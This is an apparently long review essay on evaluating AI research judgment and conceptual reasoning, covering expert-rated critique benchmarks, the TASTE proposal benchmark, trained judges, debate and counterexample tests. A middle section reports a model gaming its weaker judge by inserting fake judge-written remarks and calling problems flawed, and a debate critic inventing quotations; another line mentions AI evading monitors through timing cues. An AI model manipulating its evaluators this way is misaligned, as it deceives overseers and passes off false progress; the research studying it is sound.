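Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the paper's version and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the later one. Most critiques in the paper's version had no second rater, so a high score mainly shows that a model can predict one careful person's judgment. In the paper, Cooper and colleagues respond by citing the comparisons between raters, and say they will probably have more critiques rated twice. The later version has more critiques rated twice, but still averages about 1.5 ratings per critique.

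Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which the best AI judges disagreed with her most. This is a good way to find slips, but it cannot find mistakes that she and the models share. It may also make the models look slightly better, since it leads to corrections only where a model disagreed. The dataset keeps the original ratings, so other researchers can measure the effect.

The raters' shared background is harder to correct for. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner all work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the rubric reflects a way of thinking common in their field, for instance in measuring an objection by how far it should reduce someone's confidence. A critic from another tradition might care more about whether an objection reveals what a position takes for granted. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. Members of each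 grant panel that Carnes and Pier studied came to agree after discussion, but the panels still disagreed with one another, so seven or eight hours of discussion within one group can't show whether another group would give similar ratings. A second panel of philosophers with different training could test this by rating the same 52 critiques without talking to the first.

### Can a model succeed by recognising the style?

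In the dataset, critiques by language models are weak more often than others, while the long ones the team wrote are almost always strong. A model could therefore do well by recognising who wrote a critique, without following the argument. Cooper and colleagues warn about this and suspect it would not be very difficult. The raters did not see where a critique came from, but they could often tell when a language model had written it. If this made them harsher on those critiques, the ratings themselves would be biased.

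*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* looked at critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or below. Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, scored 29% of those written by language models at 0.9 or above, but only 10% of those written by people. Fluent, confident prose may have raised its scores, which would be the opposite of the shortcut that Cooper and colleagues worried about. Another explanation is that the team had selected some of the model-written critiques because AI judges overrated them.

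After training on the experts' ratings, the model no longer made this mistake, and most of its improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques. So it had not just learned to recognise particular phrases. It could still have relied on features that survive rewording, such as the order of the points or how specific they are. The researchers also cannot tell from rewording whether the experts were unfair to critiques by language models.

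### From good objections to good ideas

Even perfect grades for individual arguments would not settle a conclusion, because a reader would still have to judge how the arguments fit together. Suppose two critiques of a position are each graded 0.5, meaning that each should halve a reader's confidence in it. If they make independent points, together they should reduce her confidence to a quarter of its original level. If they make the same point in different words, the second should not reduce it any further. She also has to weigh the arguments in favour of the position, which LMCA does not rate separately. Well-graded arguments would probably still help a careful reader.

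LMCA also tests only whether models can judge objections, and a model that does this well may still be unable to produce original ideas. The LMCA team replies that the dataset can also test writing. For a position with three expert-rated critiques, one model writes a fourth, and a second model rates it after seeing the rubric and the three rated examples. Cooper and colleagues report that this gives fairly accurate ratings, and they hope to include such a test in the index. A model that can write good objections is useful to researchers who want to find the faults in their own arguments before others do.

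An objection can also clarify a concept. Hempel's puzzle about confirmation depended on an argument that used one word in two senses, and a critique that separated them would refute the argument and deserve a high score. But if the position is merely that bacteria are agents, pointing out that "agent" has several meanings does not refute it. Under the rubric, the critique would have to show that the claim is false in each plausible sense, so the distinction alone would score poorly, even if it was what the researcher needed. A new definition might not be an objection to anything. Turing could have written his analysis of the clerk without criticising a rival theory, and LMCA has no score for such a contribution.

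## Can AI models judge research in place of experts?

LMCA tests whether a model can tell a good objection from a bad one. Researchers also have to choose which project to start, and a bad choice can waste months of their time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models make this choice as experienced researchers do. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and for each pair a model has to say which proposal an expert preferred. Although the proposals describe experiments rather than conceptual research, nobody can look up which of two experiments would do more to make future AI systems safe.

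### How ten researchers rated the proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals written by people for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship for experimental safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work backwards from each proposal to a question that might have prompted it, and they added some questions of their own. For each of the 45 questions they kept, Claude wrote 80 short proposals, and several rounds of mostly automatic selection reduced these to three. One criterion was how closely a proposal resembled a human one, which Baig and colleagues had found to be a rough sign of quality. Selecting for this resemblance made the proposals better but less original.

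The result was 135 proposals of about 250 words each. One is about whether an AI system could evade its monitors by using clues it picks up while working, such as delays that reveal when a monitor is checking it.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then rated the proposals. Four of them read the three proposals for each question, gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher), and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Afterwards they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

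Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. This was sensible because people who have just talked to each other tend to agree whether or not they are right, as the panels in the NIH studies did. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
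|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise in agreement from 53%, for all judgments before discussion, to 68%, for strongly confident judgments after it. Discussion alone did not produce this rise, since agreement across all judgments fell slightly. Discussion may have helped the researchers judge when to be confident, because someone who is still sure after hearing a colleague's objections has better grounds for confidence. But the 68% comes from only 58 comparisons and could easily be off by 12 percentage points, so the increase from 59% for strongly confident judgments before discussion may be due to chance.

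The recorded discussions help explain why agreement was so low. Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about earlier work. Discussion can resolve both problems. But in 23%, the researchers disagreed about what experiments would show, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. In one case, a researcher liked a proposal because it was a simple first step, her partner disliked it because it merely did what the question asked, and both kept their rankings.

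Noisy judgments can also make very different things look equally good. In a separate comparison, without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers preferred Claude's proposals to reworded human ones about half the time. They also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the even split may mean that they couldn't tell which proposals were better, rather than that the two kinds were equally good.

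### How Baig and colleagues chose the pairs and estimated human accuracy

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored with strong confidence after discussion. The two proposals could answer different questions, but their scores had to be at least two points apart. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The correct answer for each pair is the proposal that the one researcher scored higher.

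Baig and colleagues then measured how often other experts agreed with a researcher about which of two proposals was better. Often nobody else had scored both, so they drew one score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed those proposals with her. If she had given proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2, drawn scores of 3 for A and 2 for B counted as agreement, because A was still ahead. They excluded pairs where the drawn scores tied. Agreement on the remaining 85 pairs was 77%.

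This method probably underestimates agreement a little, since one of the two people may be harsher than the other. When Baig and colleagues used only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The estimate also depends on which pairs the limit of ten removed. Random removals gave figures from 70% to 82%.

A single researcher supplied the answers for 38 of the 92 pairs. On 16 pairs, most of the other researchers' scores favoured the proposal that counts as the wrong answer. A model that perfectly predicted safety researchers' overall preferences would lose points on those pairs.

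### How well did the models do?

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Fable 5 did best, with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Claude Opus 5, which led the Conceptual Reasoning Index that August, scored 51%.

With only 92 pairs, luck has a large effect on these scores. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent items is

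√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.051

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about ten percentage points, either way, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs are not independent, with four proposals accounting for 40 of them.

The models scored from 41% to 60%, with an average of 52%. If 19 people tossed a coin for every pair, the luckiest would on average score about 60% and the unluckiest about 40%. The ranking therefore looks almost exactly like the result of guessing and gives no good reason to prefer one model to another. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56%, but only 40% when Baig and colleagues left out the four most common proposals. A benchmark would need about 1,000 independent pairs to reduce the margin of error to three points.

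There is some evidence that Fable 5 was not just guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time instead of comparing them. None of the other models improved with more reasoning in both formats. But a 12-point gain is only 11 pairs, and when researchers test many models, one may improve by chance.

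The researchers were probably better at this task than Fable 5, given the gap between their 77% and its 60%. The evidence is much weaker if the four common proposals are excluded, because the researchers' estimated accuracy is then about 70% and Fable 5's is 62%. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. A member of the team conceded that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 could not search the web. Both might have done better with more time and information.

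### What influenced the models' choices

When the order of the two proposals was swapped, the probability that some models gave a proposal moved by up to 25 percentage points on average. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders to reduce this problem. Part of the effect was general inconsistency. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers moved by 24 points when the order changed, and by 19 points when it saw the same pair again in the same order. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark of judgment in research and engineering, uses a stricter rule and counts an answer as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders. Under this rule, a model that always picks the first option scores 0% instead of 50%.

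Models also paid too much attention to the question that had prompted the proposals. Raters were told to judge proposals on their ideas, because every proposal answered its question well enough. But when two proposals shared a question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on which one answered it better. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, though with only 18 pairs, this is about three more correct answers per model. Favouring a proposal that answers the question would be sensible in most workplaces, so the models' main fault here was ignoring an instruction.

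Another result suggests that the models' overall verdicts left out useful information from their narrower judgments. Baig and colleagues asked five of the models separately which proposal in each pair was more important, more practical and more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their judgments of importance, which barely predicted what the researchers preferred. Their judgments of novelty predicted the researchers' preferences moderately well but carried almost no weight in the models' overall preferences. Choosing the proposal that a model judged more novel might have worked better than using its overall verdict, though someone would have to test this on new pairs.

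Giving the models examples of the researchers' earlier scores did not reliably help. Some improved, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. With examples, models often relied on crude rules, such as going by which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

### Preferred research and successful research

TASTE's labels record which proposals experts liked, and this can differ a lot from which research turns out well. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out AI-generated and human ideas, the proposals' scores were a poor guide to the finished projects' scores. A model that scored 100% on TASTE would reproduce its raters' taste, including their mistakes, while one that scored 50% might have either poor judgment or good judgment that differs from theirs.

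*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared researchers by their results instead of by preferences. In each of its eight tasks, a person or a model had to solve a problem in AI development, such as choosing data to train a model on. These researchers only described experiments, and a separate model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and reported what happened. The study measured how much computing time each researcher needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

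Jaffe and Sherburn's results show that a model can be very good at choosing experiments when it can see how they turn out. In TasteVal, the researcher learns from every experiment before designing the next, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and clear scores. TASTE instead requires a verdict on a page of text, so the TasteVal results don't show that models have better research judgment than experts or that TASTE's raters were mistaken. Choosing between untested plans may be harder for models. *rTaste* (2026), which had AI agents read new papers and propose small follow-up experiments, found that the agents were worse at judging their own proposals than at making them.

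Models may also share tastes that differ from people's. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gave models a research goal and some results from a paper, and asked which direction to pursue next. The models' choices often differed from those of the papers' authors, and several models shared some of the same differences. Asking a second model would not reveal a bias that both models share. The study does not treat the authors' choices as correct, and the models' choices may sometimes have been better.

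### A judge trained on rated arguments

Experts' ratings can be used to train models as well as test them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training Qwen 3.6-27B on LMCA's rated critiques. The model answers with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. Its rating is the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability it gives each. If it gives 8 a probability of 60% and 3 a probability of 40%, the rating is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.

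During training, a model could match an expert's middling score by splitting its probability between the top and bottom digits. To avoid this, the researchers rewarded the model for concentrating its probability around the expert's score.

They repeated the training on five splits of the data and tested each version on critiques it had not seen. The model improved every time and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. Most of the gain came from recognising worthless critiques. On one test set, the untrained model gave top marks to 29% of the 58 worthless critiques written by language models, while the trained model gave none of them top marks.

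The trained model kept its advantage on reworded critiques, so it had not just memorised phrases. But rewording hardly changed the untrained model's ratings either, so the exact wording probably never misled it. On critiques translated into Mandarin, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the five test sets. Training for longer on one split of the data largely fixed this problem and halved the original error in English.

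A more revealing test would change a critique's argument while keeping nearly all of its wording. In the puzzle about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, the good critique locates the hidden "ought" in the second premise, and the worthless one locates it in the first. Someone could alter only the few words in the good critique that identify the faulty premise. A judge that follows the argument should then give it a much lower rating, while the rating from a judge that relies on tone or structure would barely change.

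Experts' standards can clearly improve AI judges in some fields. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) turned interviews with experts into written standards for judging AI-generated news. A judge that used these standards came much closer to the experts' consensus on the quality of sources than an ordinary model did. Several of the authors work at Forum AI, which develops such judges. Once the experts had the standards, they also agreed with each other fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.7 to 0.8. A judge cannot learn a shared standard from experts who don't have one, which was mostly the case with TASTE's raters.

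### What happens when a model trains against a judge

A good judge could also help models produce better work. Developers could have a model write thousands of critiques and reward it for the ones the judge rates highly. The researchers who trained Qwen see this as a natural next step, but they expect the model to find ways to exploit the judge.

Suppose a model in training writes 100 critiques, of which 5 are good and 95 are worthless. If the judge gives top marks to every good critique and to 29% of the worthless ones, it rewards about 28 worthless critiques along with the 5 good ones. The model would mostly learn to write whatever those 28 have in common. A better judge reduces the problem but does not remove it. The trained Qwen overrated none of the 58 worthless critiques written by language models, but a judge with a true error rate of 5% would have about a 5% chance of the same result.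 Training can involve many thousands of attempts, enough for a model to find much rarer errors and then repeat the critiques that caused them.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge did not see the correct answers, but the experimenters used them to measure the trained model's accuracy. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the judge's scores kept rising.

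The model had learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems. It called problems flawed, used authoritative language, and inserted remarks written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake remarks. The judge's reports shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. On a conceptual question, nobody would have had correct answers to check against, and the rising scores would have looked like progress.

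### Training on easier tasks

One proposed remedy is to train a model only on tasks that people can grade, as in Carlsmith's physics example, and hope that the skill carries over to the hard judgments. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from alignment. People can't easily tell whether a new experiment would reveal that a model is being dishonest. But they can train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and it might learn enough about how models behave to design better tests.

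Nobody can check whether the skill has carried over to the hard task without already being able to grade that task. If the existing honesty tests measure the wrong thing, the model may become very good at predicting that instead. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either develop a theory of generalization good enough to predict when skills transfer, or find better ways to grade the hard task, at least often enough to check for transfer.

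So far there is little sign of strong transfer between benchmarks. Opus 5's lead on the Conceptual Reasoning Index did not carry over to TASTE, although TASTE is too noisy for this to mean much. In the discussion of *TASTE*, a member of the team argued that models would probably be much better by now if training on one hard-to-verify benchmark greatly improved performance on others. This is a reasonable but untested guess about how companies train models.

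### Breaking a judgment into parts

The other remedy is to divide a hard judgment into smaller ones that people or weaker models can make, though this does not help much if one of the parts is as hard as the whole. A rubric divides a judgment into criteria. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that makes an AI judge assess each criterion separately, so that a good impression on one does not influence the rest. Rao and Callison-Burch used it to compare three AI systems that write research reports, with two different models as judges. Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, but only one found a statistically significant difference between the top two. The judges disagreed on about 14–15% of the criteria that concerned listing things or going into depth, and on 28% of those that concerned critical analysis.

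Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, lets two AI systems decide which part of a problem the judge should look at. For example, a judge who is weak at chess cannot work out whether White can force a win from some position. But if one system plays White, the other plays Black, and both play perfectly, the judge only needs to recognise checkmate. Similarly, one debater might defend a long argument while the other points to its weakest step, and the judge would check only that step.

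In theory, debate could let a judge who can make only quick checks settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question (for example, as its square). PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take an astronomical amount of time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) warns that this doesn't mean people could supervise an AI system on all such problems, because even superhuman systems are unlikely to solve the hardest cases. It argues that the theory should instead consider what such systems can learn.

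Kenton and colleagues tested a short form of debate in their mathematics experiment. After the model wrote a solution, a copy of the model acted as a critic and argued that the answer was wrong. The critic earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The solver reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The critic therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points, or about 45%, that the solver lost by training with a fallible judge. More importantly, the critic largely prevented accuracy from declining as training continued.

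However, the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle mistakes. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. The researchers think such training will probably lead to exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters, and they have not yet shown that debate works where answers cannot be checked.

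### Obfuscated arguments

Debate has a more fundamental problem, which remains even when the judge is honest and has plenty of time. A dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that nobody, including the debater, knows which one is wrong. The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to point to the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments in which people debated one another.

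Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is false. An opponent who challenges a step at random has a one in a thousand chance of picking the false one, and otherwise the judge finds the step sound. If the judge let her win by saying only that there must be an error somewhere, she could defeat every long argument, including the correct ones.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a version of debate meant to prevent this. One system breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true but does not have to find the flaw. They proved that an honest debater can then win without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes that small errors in these estimates do not change the overall answer.

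Conceptual arguments may often break this assumption. Suppose a list of 101 systems runs from a person to a thermostat, each only slightly different from the one before. A debater argues that if one system on the list is an agent, the next must be too, and concludes that a thermostat is an agent because a person is. Each of the 100 steps might seem 99% certain. If they were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An opponent who attacks any single step will probably lose, although the whole argument is more likely to fail than to succeed. There may be no false step to find, because the meaning of "agent" can shift a little at each one. If the judge raised her estimate for each step from 99% to 99.9%, the chance that all of them hold would rise to about 90%.

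The steps are also not independent, since they all rely on the same unclear word. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing forms of debate lack a good way to combine uncertain parts that depend on one another, and that some parts of a hard question will still need difficult judgments on which experts disagree. Dividing the question is worthwhile if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but for most conceptual questions nobody has measured whether they do.

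## How can a new concept or framework be tested?

Experts and AI judges mostly evaluate a concept by reading about it. An evaluator can also look for cases where the concept fails, or try using it. Philosophers have tested definitions with counterexamples since ancient Greece. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what one owes. Socrates asks about someone who lends you a weapon while sane and wants it back after going mad. Returning it would repay the debt but would not be just, so the definition fails.

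### Counterexamples

Philosophy students sometimes make a game of this. One player defines a word, another describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first player repairs the definition. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models play it. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote short starting definitions for 20 words, including "friend", "game" and "to lie". Each round then had two steps:

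1. One copy of a model received the current definition and described a realistic situation that the definition would misclassify.
2. Another copy revised the definition. Its instructions ruled out switching to a different concept, making the definition trivial, or merely listing exceptions.

In the long version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. In the short version, Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for 10 rounds. The two versions produced 7,200 counterexamples and repairs.

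A valid counterexample shows that a definition includes something it shouldn't or leaves out something it should include. An invalid one describes a case that the definition already handles, or one that is too confusing or unrealistic to count. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of the counterexamples from the short version, and Opus 4.5 judged the same 60.

One chain began with the definition of a game as an activity done for fun. The first counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. Poker is still a game, so the definition was too narrow. All five people and Opus accepted this counterexample, and a model then repaired the definition. The next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, which the new definition apparently excluded. Opus accepted this one too, claiming that psychologists, game theorists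 and ordinary speakers all call make-believe a game. Four of the five people rejected it because they did not think make-believe without rules is a game. If they were right, widening the definition to include it would have made the definition worse.

On average, the human raters accepted 32% of the 60 counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60%. By the paper's counts, a human rater agreed with only 47% of Opus's acceptances but 90% of its rejections. An evaluator could therefore use such a judge to throw out bad counterexamples, but should not rely on it to confirm good ones.

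The human raters also disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa for pairs of raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, and Opus's agreement with the majority was slightly higher, at 0.42. In one case, the definition of accusing someone was saying that they did something wrong, and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters thought this refuted the definition, a fourth thought the mother was accusing the child, and the fifth found the definition ambiguous.

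Over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose slightly in the first two rounds and then stopped rising. The share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid fell from 48% to 9%. Showing the models the earlier rounds made little difference. The later definitions read like lists of special cases, and some repairs undid earlier ones. In the chains that Opus wrote alone, the requirement that an expert understand principles appeared or disappeared about four times in ten rounds.

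Valid counterexamples may have become rarer because the models had to produce an objection in every round, even when they had no good one, and the next model then repaired a fault that did not exist. This is likelier than the definitions having improved and become harder to attack, because the accuracy ratings should then have kept rising too. Discarding invalid counterexamples before the repair step might help, but Drucker and Mahowald did not try this.

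Their study has other limits. People judged only 60 counterexamples and none of the final definitions, so the accuracy ratings depend entirely on Opus. No philosophers played 50 rounds for comparison. Some of the words may have no good definition. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein used "game" as his example of a word whose uses share only overlapping similarities, although Bernard Suits later defended a definition of it.

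A definition that survives many attempted counterexamples matches people's verdicts about particular cases, but it may still explain nothing. "A game is whatever competent speakers call a game" is hard to refute, and so is a definition with a long enough list of exceptions. An evaluator can guard against both by limiting the definition's length and banning the defined word and its synonyms from it. Testing by counterexample also assumes that people's verdicts are correct. When people still called whales fish, the whale would have been a counterexample to the zoologists' definition of "fish", but the zoologists were right to exclude whales anyway.

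### Cases chosen in advance

In the Counterexample Game, the critic sees the definition before choosing a case. A discrimination test reverses the order. The evaluator first lists cases and records whether the concept must include or exclude each one, and someone else then applies the definition to them. Recording these verdicts first makes it harder to excuse a bad result by deciding afterwards that a case didn't matter.

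The choice of cases matters more than the number. Suppose the list for "agent" contains a person, a dog, a rock and a cloud. A definition that detects only whether something is alive would pass. The evaluator needs cases where life and agency come apart:

| | Alive | Not alive |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | a dog chasing a rabbit | a company planning a merger |
| Not an agent | a dormant seed | a rock |

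The seed and the company are near misses, cases that resemble a clear case in most respects but differ in one that matters. A definition that detects life gets both wrong. Oppenheim's comparison of linear and nonlinear theories was the same kind of test, and GPT-5's criterion for quantum mechanics failed it.

The table also shows the test's weakness, because many people would deny that a company is an agent. An evaluator can avoid such disputes by using only cases on which several people independently agree, but people often want a definition precisely to settle the disputed cases. The test is therefore better at exposing bad definitions than at choosing between two plausible ones.

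AI assistants create a further problem because they can write so many definitions that a worthless one may pass by chance. A definition that sorts ten cases into two groups at random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting them all right, so if an assistant generates 1,000 such definitions, about one should pass. An assistant that has seen the cases can also fit its definition to them. Evaluators therefore need a second list of cases that neither the assistant nor the person choosing among its answers has seen.

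A vague definition can also pass a test because people rely on their existing idea of the concept when they apply it. If someone defines an agent as "a system with genuine purposes", for example, people will judge cases by what they already consider an agent and reach the expected verdicts. The evaluator should ask them which observable feature decided each case. If they can't say, the definition has only restated the concept in other words.

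### Can other people use the concept?

The author of a framework can usually make it fit a new case, because she knows what it is supposed to imply. A transfer test therefore gives the framework to people who had no part in writing it. For a framework about agency, the procedure might look like this:

1. The evaluator collects new cases that the author has not discussed.
2. She randomly divides some capable graduate students into two groups. One group studies the framework, and the other spends the same time on the existing literature.
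3. Each student judges the cases alone and explains the verdict.
4. Both groups then try to solve a problem that existed before the framework did, such as proving a theorem or resolving a known paradox.

If the students with the framework agree more often and solve more of the older problems than the comparison group, they have learned something from it that they can use without the author's help. A framework that only introduces new names should fail, since new names don't help anyone decide a new case. The comparison group is necessary because good students might credit the framework for solving problems they could have solved without it.

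A framework needs more than agreement to pass. If someone defined an agent as anything that weighs more than ten kilograms, the students would agree almost perfectly about new cases, but most of their verdicts would be absurd. The older problems make it harder for a bad framework to pass, because the author did not choose them to suit her framework. Predictions that she records before anyone has examined the cases also make it harder.

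A system can learn from many cases without finding the idea that connects them. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), a Chinese newspaper report by Zhang (张, 2026), describes an experiment on planetary orbits by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues. They gave an AI model several simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something, but it produced a different law of gravity for each solar system, and all of them were wrong. Newton's law is valuable largely because a person who has learned it from one solar system can use it in the next.

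The evidence on AI-generated concepts consists of isolated examples. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions, although it also relied on ideas from the existing literature. They helped prove something nobody had proved before, which is a strong result. Mathematicians can test whether the abstractions transfer by trying them on other problems.

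In another case, a model found a simple formula hidden in the complicated expressions of a physics paper. Anthropic (2026) mentions in a research roundup that the team behind the paper had already applied the same approach to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. This is a useful sign, but the people reporting the success also developed the approach, so it doesn't show that outsiders can use it. A simpler formula is also a smaller advance than a new concept. A controlled comparison like the one with two groups of students is still only a proposal.

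### Rediscovering a known breakthrough

Another kind of test evaluates the assistant rather than a particular concept. Evaluators withhold a breakthrough that people have already made and check whether the assistant can make it again. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version in February 2026 and called it the Einstein test. In Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggests training a system only on knowledge available by 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that managed this would have artificial general intelligence, or the full range of human mental abilities.

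Passing would be strong evidence that the system can form important concepts, since it could not have read about the theory. The system's next concept could still be bad, just as some of Einstein's later theories were wrong despite his success with relativity.

Several groups have begun to train the models that such a test needs. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one only on text from before 1900. According to Zhang, he then described to it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets of energy. But it did not develop the idea, and it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books without following the physics. The answer about pulses is also weak evidence of insight, because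 someone who knows the later theory can easily read it into a vague answer.

Old documents often contain newer text, which can leak later knowledge into a model trained on them. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. Documents with signs of later origin were filtered out, yet the model still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such leakage can come from wrong dates in a catalogue or from a modern introduction to an old book. The page for one of Hla's models, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, notes that his standard version was trained on some text from after 1900. Leakage also occurs in Chinese texts. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, mentions another project whose author thought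 that his texts were all from before 1424 but later found eighteenth-century editorial additions in 19% of them.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from their texts. Training a model to answer questions usually involves examples written by modern people or models. To keep out modern knowledge, they required each example answer to use only words from an old source passage, apart from common words like "the". They then measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of historical events, which was lower for events after 1913. This suggests that the cutoff mostly worked. But a measure based on thousands of events can't rule out a few leaked sentences, and one sentence about curved space might be enough to compromise a test on general relativity.

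The historical models are also weak because they have little data to learn from. Luo and colleagues assembled a corpus of 54 billion tokens, while developers train leading modern models on many trillions. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of that corpus, though its books include some science too. Scanning errors make learning less efficient. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Both teams used English texts, but much of the physics and geometry that Einstein relied on was in German or French.

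We can learn little from a historical model's failure to rediscover relativity. On a set of hard school science questions, most of which offer four answers, the model by Luo and colleagues was right 27.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. Some of the questions are unfair to a model whose training text ends in 1913, but a model with this score had no realistic chance of finding general relativity. Historical models may also have learned more than their written answers show. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to the right answer, but they could not compete with commercial models when they had to write one.

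**Hints.** Hla also gave his model one of Einstein's thought experiments. A person in a closed lift can't tell whether the lift is standing on Earth or accelerating through empty space, which suggests that gravity and acceleration are closely related. This was one of the main ideas behind general relativity, so a model that receives it has a large part of the discovery. The choice of cutoff year can reveal just as much. Einstein published the idea in 1907, so a model with Hassabis's cutoff of 1911 could learn it from its training data.

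Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks such ideas are the hard part. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) concedes that a modern language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that language models can't form those assumptions themselves, because Einstein had too little data to generalise from and could not deduce them from anything else. One historical case does not establish such a strong claim about what models can never do, but the argument does give testers a good reason to record exactly which assumptions they supplied to the model.

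A tester who asks an AI for a better theory of gravity has already done some of Einstein's work by choosing the problem, even if the prompt mentions no physics after 1911. Few physicists in 1911 thought that gravity urgently needed a new theory. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that a breakthrough on the scale of general relativity requires finding the right question and pursuing a risky hypothesis for long enough to test it.

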